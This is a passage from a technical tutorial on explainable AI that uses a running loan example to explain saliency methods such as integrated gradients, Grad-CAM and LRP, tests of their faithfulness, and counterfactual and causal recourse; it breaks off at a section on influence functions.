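Averaging over close neighbours doesn't help when a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and averages the slopes along the way:

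IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The values add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. On the loan formula, integrated gradients gives (1, −2) with an average borrower as the baseline and (−1, −4) with borrower A as the baseline. Both match the SHAP values for the same comparisons.

The methods give different results on the larger loan formula, which also subtracts income × debt. Its gradient at this applicant is (1, −2.5), so gradient times input is (0.5, −2.5). That sums to −2, although her score of 3.5 is only 1.5 below the average borrower's. Integrated gradients gives (0.75, −2.25), which sums to the correct −1.5 and again matches the SHAP values. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a series of steps. Ten steps give (0.725, −2.275) here, a total of −1.55.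 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the actual difference in scores, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Anyone auditing a map can compare its total with that difference in minutes.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can give different attributions. If the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first feature, while Shapley's formula attributes half to each. This is consistent with Shapley's uniqueness proof, which covers only rules that use the values v(S), because integrated gradients also uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues made separate uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations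 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of properties that single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

These theorems don't specify which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image or, for text, word vectors set to zero. But a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, even when they are part of the object, as in a picture of a black ball. An image of random noise also contains no objects, but using it as the baseline produces a different map.

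### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the analysis away from pixels. An image network of the convolutional type applies many small filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, an activation map, that is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids Aₖ from the last such layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

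αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a layer has two grids of four cells each. The first holds 3, 1, 0, 0 and has a weight of 0.5, and the second holds 0, 2, 0, 4 and has a weight of −0.25. The weighted totals are 1.5, 0, 0 and −1, so the map highlights only the first cell. The fourth cell counted against the class, but the map leaves it blank, just like the third, which had no effect.

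Grad-CAM assumes that one average weight per grid is enough and that each cell still corresponds to the same part of the picture. HiResCAM, a later variant, drops the averaging and multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating classes. The last layer of the networks they used has only 14 by 14 cells, so its maps are coarse. They sharpened each map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The loan model has no filters, so it has no Grad-CAM map.

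### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing the output score among the pixels instead of measuring slopes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. The most common rule gives each unit i a share of the relevance Rⱼ of every unit j it feeds:

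Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

The wᵢⱼ are the network's weights, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero and has the same sign as the sum beside it. The applicant's score of 4 consists of 5 from the constant, +1 from income and −2 from debt, and LRP returns those pieces. For a network of many layers, the analyst may choose a different rule for each type of layer, so a description that says only that LRP was used is incomplete. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses one rule for the final layer and another for the filters.

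Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further rules. They pass information between words by attention, which computes O = AV, where V holds the content of each word and A holds weights for how much each word draws on every other. The network computes A from two more sets of numbers, Q and K, followed by a softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP passed no relevance through the blocks between the attention layers. Within attention, CP-LRP (2022) holds A fixed and sends all the relevance to V, while AttnLRP (2024) sends half to V and half to A, then passes A's half back through the softmax to Q and K. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input with altered gradients, so it needs only one backward pass. *Always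 Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which works on the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps, so it can handle new architectures.

Splitting a product in half would divide the −0.5 from income × debt in the larger loan formula evenly, as SHAP does. With three factors, however, the result depends on the order in which the code multiplies them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the code computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 8 to each factor in both cases. AttnLRP's maps for two small attention networks, built for the paper to compute the same function in different orders, had a correlation of only 0.79.

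They also compared the maps with the effect of removing one word at a time from the input to BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews it was 0.26 and 0.25. Removing single words is an imperfect test because if "dreadful" and "awful" would each be enough for a negative verdict, removing only one of them changes nothing.

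| Method | Output for the applicant (income, debt) | Choices that change the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −2) | Target output, units, signs |
| Gradient times input | (1, −2) | Target output, where zero lies |
| SmoothGrad | (2, −2) | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | (1, −2) from the average borrower, (−1, −4) from A | Baseline, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | None | Layer, target output |
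| LRP | (1, −2), plus 5 for the constant | Rule for each layer |

### Randomising the weights

A convincing map may show little more than the outlines in the picture. An auditor should therefore first replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and make the map again, which takes little time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages from the output end to the input, and ran similar tests on smaller networks that recognised digits and clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector,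 a simple program that marks outlines without using a model. In a companion test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its label.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The signs of their values were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after many stages. Multiplication by the input explains this, because random slopes times a picture of a bird still look like a bird. (For a linear model, integrated gradients equals the weights times the distance from the baseline. The 2018 paper prints half of that, which is a slip.)

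The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on how the auditor compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, although the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity alone suggests a clear failure, but any two smooth maps without negative values tend to score high on that measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids structural similarity, another popular measure, because traces of the input survive randomisation and can keep the score high. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses one minus the absolute correlation, which would count a map with every sign reversed as unchanged. Comparing both the signed ranking and the overlap of the top regions is safer.

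*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, repeats the test with five sets of random weights. It also compares each map with the input, which shows directly how much of the map just reproduces that input. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well in the study.

The choice of images can also produce a false failure. If each picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both react mainly to that object, so their maps can look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies to Adebayo and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test with several objects or parts of objects in each image, and guided backpropagation passed it. An auditor who sees a failure should repeat the test on more varied images before rejecting the method.

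Passing these checks proves little, because a program that printed the model's weights in scrambled order would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Deleting and inserting regions

If a map passes the randomisation test, the auditor next tests whether the highlighted regions matter to the model's output. In a deletion test, the auditor removes the highest-ranked regions first, a few percent at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good ranking gives a large area. Some researchers instead run the deletion test with the lowest-ranked regions first, where a good ranking also gives a large area, so the auditor has to check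 which regions were removed first before comparing scores.

A score means little without a baseline for comparison. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, includes two baselines: a random ranking and one that always favours the centre of the frame. The centre baseline is sensible because people tend to keep what they are filming in the middle of the frame.

The loan model shows why the replacement value matters. Replacing the applicant's income with the average lowers her score from 4 to 3, but replacing it with borrower A's income raises the score to 5. In an image, the usual replacement is a grey, black or blurred patch, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that confidence may fall simply because the network was not trained on such images. A deletion test can also favour maps made with the same replacement that the test uses. For example, painting regions black favours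 integrated gradients with a black baseline.

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), Sakib, Aranya and colleagues tested saliency maps for models that label every pixel of a photograph. A method that masks regions one by one and records the drop in confidence did best on the deletion test, as expected, because the test uses nearly the same procedure. A Grad-CAM-like method did best on the insertion test, but Sakib and colleagues observe that this test tends to favour broad maps, so they do not rank methods by insertion alone.

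Researchers now build some maps by searching directly for high scores on these tests, so a high score is not independent evidence that such a map is faithful. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries many sets of regions and keeps those that best preserve the model's output. Some regions are useful only together, and a search that adds the best single region at each step can miss them. In one example, such a search had an insertion score of 0.772, and starting from a well-chosen set raised it to 0.889. Better evidence of faithfulness comes from another experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which masking the chosen regions corrected 94% and 96% of the hallucinated answers from two vision-language models.

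*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises the areas under the two curves, but it scores the results with two kinds of replacement. It also adds another measure, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. An auditor can copy both precautions with little extra effort.

### Retraining and realistic replacements

Retraining deals with the objection that the model has never seen damaged images. ROAR, a 2018 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, removes the pixels a saliency map ranks highest, trains a new model on the damaged images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with blank patches, a fall should mean that the removed pixels carried information. Several popular methods did about as well as a random ranking.

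ROAR tests a different model from the one under audit. If the lender's formula used debt alone, and income and debt were correlated, a model retrained without debt would use income instead and recover part of the lost accuracy. Debt would then look less important than it was to the original formula. The shape of the blank area can also reveal the class, since a network trained on images with bird-shaped holes can learn to label them as birds.

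Retraining also gives little information about a single prediction. If the lender drops debt from the four training records and fits the formula again, the loss rises from 4 to 20. Dropping income has the same effect, so the two features are equally informative about the four borrowers, even though debt contributed twice as much as income to this applicant's score. Retraining requires the training data, and it is worth the effort when an auditor wants to compare methods over a whole dataset.

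The alternative is to keep the model and fill in the removed pixels realistically. ROAD, a later benchmark, fills each removed pixel from its surroundings and adds a little noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs ROAD in two orders, most relevant pixels first and least relevant first, removing from 10% to 90% of the image. A realistic fill can fail in the opposite way from a black patch, because if the surrounding pixels are enough to reconstruct the object, replacing it removes no information and an accurate map gets a poor score. Transformers also allow attention masking, which leaves the chosen patches out of the attention computation, so no replacement colour is needed.

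### A breast MRI study with four kinds of replacement

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen directly compared seven methods of making saliency maps. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their transformer was right 57% of the time. To test the maps, they deleted patches in steps of 5%, replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or using attention masking. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

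| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients. With black patches, the best method beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Black patches evidently ruined the prediction wherever they were placed, so good and useless maps received nearly the same score.

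Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a narrower claim. The same two methods came top under all four replacements, and the gaps between them, at most 0.010, are well within the reported confidence intervals. The replacement decided how clearly the test separated good maps from bad ones, more than which maps came out ahead. (The figures for one other method, GMAR, are best ignored, since the paper's two results tables give it 0.412 and 0.445 for what appears to be the same test.)

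Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while attention maps show where information flows without reference to a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is not far from random and worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using the target class, and a fair comparison has to give that information to every method or to none. The study covers one fairly weak model and one task, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other models or tasks.

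### Stability of the model and the method

Auditors sometimes also ask that a model's explanations be stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a claim of stability is meaningless unless it names the explanation method. They trained three image networks on chest X-rays and made saliency maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage in which training adjusts all the layers. Using only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times, they measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

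| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both derive from Grad-CAM. Measured by overlap, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. This difference is enough to show that stability doesn't depend on the network alone, which supports Elangovan and Ting's central argument. However, ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both methods, so the change is not the "complete architectural reversal" they describe.

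A bigger problem is that the stability ranking depends on the measure. The last two columns, which Elangovan and Ting report but don't discuss, give the correlation between the maps before and after fine-tuning. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network by this measure but the least stable by overlap, whichever method the analyst uses. Anyone making a stability claim therefore has to name the measure as well as the model and the method. The advice to prefer DenseNet201 where explanations matter is based only on overlap.

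Stability may also not have been desirable in this experiment. Fine-tuning changed the weights and improved the predictions, so a faithful map should have changed wherever the basis for the network's predictions did. An edge detector, which ignores the weights, would have scored a perfect 1 on both measures. To test a method's stability, an auditor should keep the weights fixed and alter the picture slightly, as Sakib and colleagues did with noise, blur, flips and small shifts in brightness and contrast. The auditor should then check that the prediction stays the same and compare the maps.

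## Generating counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for the loan applicant has to add two points to her score, which takes one unit of change in either feature. She could cut her debt from 1 to 0, raise her income from 0.5 to 1.5, or do half of each and end up with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5. All three changes bring her score to exactly 6, as do countless others, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them.

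### The objective and the search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the rule that many later methods build on. It selects the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 6. The squared term penalises missing that target, d is the distance between the two applications, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. Unlike training, the search changes the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

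The method maximises over λ because any fixed value leaves the result slightly short of the target. Suppose d is the sum of the squared changes. With λ = 1, the best x′ has an income of 0.94 and a debt of 0.56 and scores 5.78, so the lender would still refuse it. With λ = 10, the score rises to 5.98. Taking the maximum makes the penalty for even a tiny miss infinite, so only inputs that reach the target remain. In practice, Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps until the result is close enough. An analyst who does the same should aim slightly above the cut-off, or at least check the model's decision on the result.

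A linear model needs no search. The shortest straight-line route to the cut-off follows the weights, and its length depends on the gap:

change = gap × w / (w₁² + w₂²) = 2 × (2, −2) / 8 = (0.5, −0.5)

This is the combined change to income 1 and debt 0.5. For neural networks, Wachter and colleagues run gradient descent on the input from several random starting points and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck in a poor solution. Gradient descent doesn't work on a decision tree, whose output is flat except where it jumps. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists alternatives that work on trees, including integer programming, logic solvers and genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm only needs to query the model, so an outside auditor can use it too.

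### How the distance changes the advice

The three options for the loan applicant rank differently under different distances.

| Change | Income | Debt | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes | Sum with debt counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut debt only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise income only | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.5 |

Straight-line distance favours spreading the change over both features. If the lender thinks debt is twice as hard to change as income and doubles its weight, the sum of changes favours raising income alone. With equal weights, that sum is the same for raising income, reducing debt or doing some of each, and a search from random starting points could return any of the three. Two applicants with identical files might then get different advice. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, treat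 such differences as a fairness problem in their own right. In their example, a model refuses two people with comparable finances, and one explanation suggests a higher salary while the other suggests a co-signer and a better credit score.

Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum of changes, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. This is the typical distance of the feature's values from their median, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. The sum also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the advice shorter. (Among the four borrowers, every value is 1 away from a median of 0, so the division has no effect.)

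They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, and the question was what would bring the prediction up to average. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so this is useless. The search had preferred to change the grade average because it is measured in smaller numbers. After rescaling by the standard deviation, the answer was 2.9 and 34.1. The recommended distance left the grade average alone and raised the exam score to 34.9. (The rescaled formula in the paper divides the squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the units still have some effect.)

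### Features that cannot change and applicants who do not exist

The closest counterfactual may require an impossible change. Karimi and colleagues sort features into three kinds. A person's race is immutable. A credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as paying bills on time. A bank balance is actionable, meaning the person can change it directly. Some actionable features can change only in one direction or within limits.

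If the loan applicant lives on a fixed pension, the only advice left is to cut her debt to 0. If her debt is a mortgage that she cannot repay early, she has to raise her income to 1.5. But the four past borrowers' incomes range only from −1 to +1. If the lender limits the search to that range and holds her debt constant, her best possible score is 5 and no counterfactual exists. It is better to tell her this than to relax the limits until the search finds one.

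An auditor should also run the search with no features fixed. In the law school example, the closest counterfactuals for both Black students included a change of race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depends on race. Fixing race from the start would have hidden this dependence. Wachter and colleagues point out that a feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't show that the model ignores it. The white students' counterfactuals came from the same network but left race unchanged.

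A counterfactual can respect every limit and still describe a person who could not exist. This problem, called implausibility, is most serious for images. Changing many pixels by amounts too small to see can make a network classify an image as a different object. The altered image is formally a valid counterfactual, but it explains very little. Researchers who attack networks this way use nearly the same search as those who generate counterfactuals.

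Checking each feature's range misses counterfactuals whose values are plausible individually but unrealistic in combination. One remedy is to choose the counterfactual from real records. For the loan applicant, this means borrower A, the only one the model approves. A is realistic, but the straight-line distance is 2.06 instead of 0.71. A lender with thousands of records would probably find someone closer.

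*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the search for counterfactuals. The method generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the model when they differ from real examples of the target class. This reduced the paper's measure of implausibility by up to 90%. It also made the models less sensitive to protected features, those a person cannot change, so the changes to other features needed to reach a counterfactual were 19% smaller on average. A lender that is still building its model can use this method, but an auditor cannot, because the model under audit already exists.

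### Offering several alternatives

One counterfactual may be impractical for reasons the lender doesn't know about, so it makes sense to offer a few. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

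where the entries of the matrix K are 1 / (1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ). The determinant, det(K), is zero if two of the counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. For a pair at distance D it is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². DiCE measures distance as the average change per feature, so the debt-only and income-only options are 1 apart and have a determinant of 0.75. Pairing the debt-only option with the half-and-half one gives 0.56. All three are equally far from the original application by this measure, so DiCE would favour the first pair, and the applicant would see two different routes to a loan.

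DiCE also replaces Wachter and colleagues' squared loss with a hinge loss. If the target score is 6, the squared loss penalises a score of 7 as heavily as a score of 5. The hinge loss falls to zero once the output is past the cut-off by a sufficient margin. After the search, DiCE resets features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, as long as the decision stays favourable.

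On four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the model's decision, even when the researchers asked for ten per input. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or failed to change the decision. DiCE's greater variety also meant that its counterfactuals were, on average, farther from the original input.

Varied suggestions can still be unusable. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high school education, whose income the model predicted to be below $50,000, one of DiCE's suggestions gave her a master's degree, a husband, an age of 65 and a different sex. Users can prevent some of this by holding features constant or limiting their range. Mothilal and colleagues also filter out results that break known causal rules, such as those that raise a person's level of education but lower their age.

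### From a changed input to an action

Even a realistic counterfactual only describes the feature values the applicant needs. Recourse means the actions that would get her to those values, and one action can change several features. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a man with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank lends if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and his total is $200,000. If he changes only one feature, he needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

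Suppose, however, that people in his position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to his balance, bringing the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. He therefore needs less than half the raise in the counterfactual.

To calculate this, the analyst needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. Here the equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects his savings. The calculation has three steps:

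1. Work out U from his present situation: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set his salary to the new value of 85,000.
3. Recompute his balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Causal recourse searches over actions instead of inputs. It looks for the cheapest action whose results, including the side effects, change the decision.

Advice can also fail because changing one feature changes others. If each extra unit of income lets the loan applicant pay off half a unit of debt, she needs to raise her income by only 0.67. But if a better-paid job means moving to an expensive city, and each extra unit of income adds half a unit of debt, raising her income to 1.5, the level given in the counterfactual, leaves her with a score of 5, and she is still refused. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features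 don't affect any others.

The researchers compared the two approaches for 50 people in a German dataset whom a model had classed as credit risks. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one man, the counterfactual was to be six years older, while causal recourse was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These differences depend on the causal equations, which the researchers fitted to the data after assuming which features affect which. If the assumed effects are wrong, the easier action may not work.

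The main weakness of this approach is that it needs causal equations, which a lender rarely knows. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes two later methods by Karimi and colleagues that need less knowledge. One averages over many possible equations, and the other uses only the average effect of an action. Both did better than methods that ignore this uncertainty, though only on synthetic data. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causality out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and unnecessary for some uses, such as helping a person spot an error in their file. I think leaving causality out is fine for explaining a decision, but not for giving advice that someone would spend years following.

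### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

An action can win approval without making the applicant any more likely to repay. If she moved her debt into a relative's name, her recorded debt would fall to 0 and her score would rise to 6, just as if she had paid the debt off.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call the change in the decision acceptance and the change in the true outcome improvement. One of their examples is a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid. Taking cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get them through the door, but they are just as infectious. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse both aim only at acceptance, so they can recommend the cough drops. ICR instead looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

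P(good true outcome | action, present features) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen level of confidence. This restricts the advice to causes of the outcome, such as vaccination. Acceptance usually follows if the model predicts well. With a suitable model that accepts people above a predicted probability t, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. In the three where gaming the model was possible, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. On the dataset about hiring programmers, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding more commits (saved code changes). ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes much more effort, so some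 applicants would prefer the other advice. The simulations also gave ICR the correct causal model, which no real employer has.

Advice that games the model can stop working once people follow it. Suppose another refused applicant, with the same file, hides her debt and gets the loan, but repays only at the level of a 4. The lender adds her to the records with an income of 0.5, a debt of 0 and a repayment score of 4, then trains the model again. The new formula is approximately

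score = 4.62 + 1.81 × income − 2 × debt

After retraining, an application with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0 scores 5.52, and the lender refuses it. If the applicant had actually paid off her debt and repaid her loan at the level expected for a score of 6, her record would have fitted the old formula exactly, and retraining would not have changed the formula.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study this effect in general. They call advice performatively valid if the best model trained on the new data also accepts everyone whom the old model would accept after they follow the advice. They prove that advice can fail this test when it changes features that are effects of the outcome instead of causes, or even when such features only influence which action it recommends. In their experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse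 often failed the test, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid in a wide range of settings.

### When the lender retrains the model

Advice based on a counterfactual explanation can fail after retraining, even if nobody has gamed the model. Different models can fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), so a counterfactual that only just reaches the cut-off under one can fall below it under another. Robust methods look for a change that would reach the cut-off under all such models.

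Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, consider every model whose training loss is within a margin ε of the minimum. For a linear model with squared loss, these models form an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters, and the lowest score that any of them gives to an input x is

score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and x includes a 1 for the model's constant. The search then requires this lowest score, not just the ordinary one, to reach the target.

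The loan model's minimum loss is 4. If the lender might adopt any formula with a loss of up to 4.4, ε is 0.4 and the amount to subtract is √(0.1 × (1 + income² + debt²)). The lowest scores are then 5.65 for cutting debt, 5.53 for doing half of each and 5.35 for raising income. None of the three is safe, but cutting debt comes closest because it leaves the applicant nearest to the average borrower, where the formulas differ least. The nearest robust counterfactual has an income of 1.07 and a debt of 0.33. Its ordinary score is 6.48, and the applicant has to move about 24% farther to reach it than to do half of each.

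Turbal and colleagues compared ElliCE with three other robust methods on a diabetes dataset. They retrained a neural network with different random seeds and counted how often a counterfactual worked on every retrained version. In a harder test, they altered the trained network's weights to produce varied models with nearly the same loss.

| Method | Valid on all retrained networks | Distance | Valid on all altered networks | Distance |
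|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

After plain retraining, between 2% and 52% of the counterfactuals failed on at least one network. All four methods were designed to withstand model changes, so ordinary counterfactuals would probably fail more often. But an applicant faces only the lender's next model, so her chance of being refused by it is lower than these failure rates.

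ElliCE's counterfactuals were 16% farther from the original input than ROAR's in the retraining test and 73% farther in the harder test. ROAR's and PROPLACE's distances were the same in both tests, so part of ElliCE's advantage comes from requiring larger changes. Its advantage also depends on the data. On German credit records, with counterfactuals chosen from real cases, ElliCE and two other methods all stayed valid at least 98% of the time after retraining, at almost equal distances. For neural networks, ElliCE's guarantee covers only changes to the last layer, but retraining changes every layer.

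Some of the burden of robustness comes from algorithms that fail to find the best recourse. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the best robust recourse for linear models and their close relatives. It scores recourse by combining the size of the change with how badly it could miss under the worst permitted model, so lower scores are better. For logistic regression on two loan datasets, ROAR's scores were between 21% and 2,500% higher than the new algorithm's. The largest gap was between averages of 1.04 for ROAR and 0.04 for the new algorithm, and ROAR's results there varied widely from case to case (standard deviation 1.75).

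Their proof of optimality covers fewer cases than they state. It assumes that the worst model differs from the original in a single weight, which is true if the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, as in this comparison. The assumption fails for straight-line distance, because spreading the change over several weights can lower the score more. With two features both equal to 1 and a limit of 1, changing one weight lowers the score by 1, but changing both by about 0.71 lowers it by about 1.41.

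Robust methods also protect only against the model changes they allow for. The formula the lender learned from the hidden debt has a loss of 4.73 on the original four records, above the limit of 4.4. The robust counterfactual scores about 5.9 under that formula, so the lender would refuse it.

The cut-off can also move. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, study lenders and employers that accept a fixed number of people in each round. In their example, four people apply for two places, and the cut-off turns out to be 0.51. The two who were refused raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher. That newcomer takes one of the two places, so one of the people who followed the advice is refused again, although the model hasn't changed. Ceccon and colleagues train a program in a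 simulation to recommend a higher target that should stay valid for a set number of rounds. If the target is too high, fewer people reach it and more give up, so the program also has to account for how many applicants can follow the advice.

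## Estimating the effect of training examples with influence functions

After the lender trained on one extra record, from the applicant who hid her debt, the new formula refused an application that the old one would have approved. The four original records also shaped the old formula, and an auditor may want to know how much each of them contributed to the refusal. The direct method is to delete a record, retrain the model and measure the change in the applicant's score, which is called the record's leave-one-out effect. Measuring this for every record takes one training run per record, which is impractical for a large model. An influence function estimates all the effects from one trained model.

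### Deriving the formula

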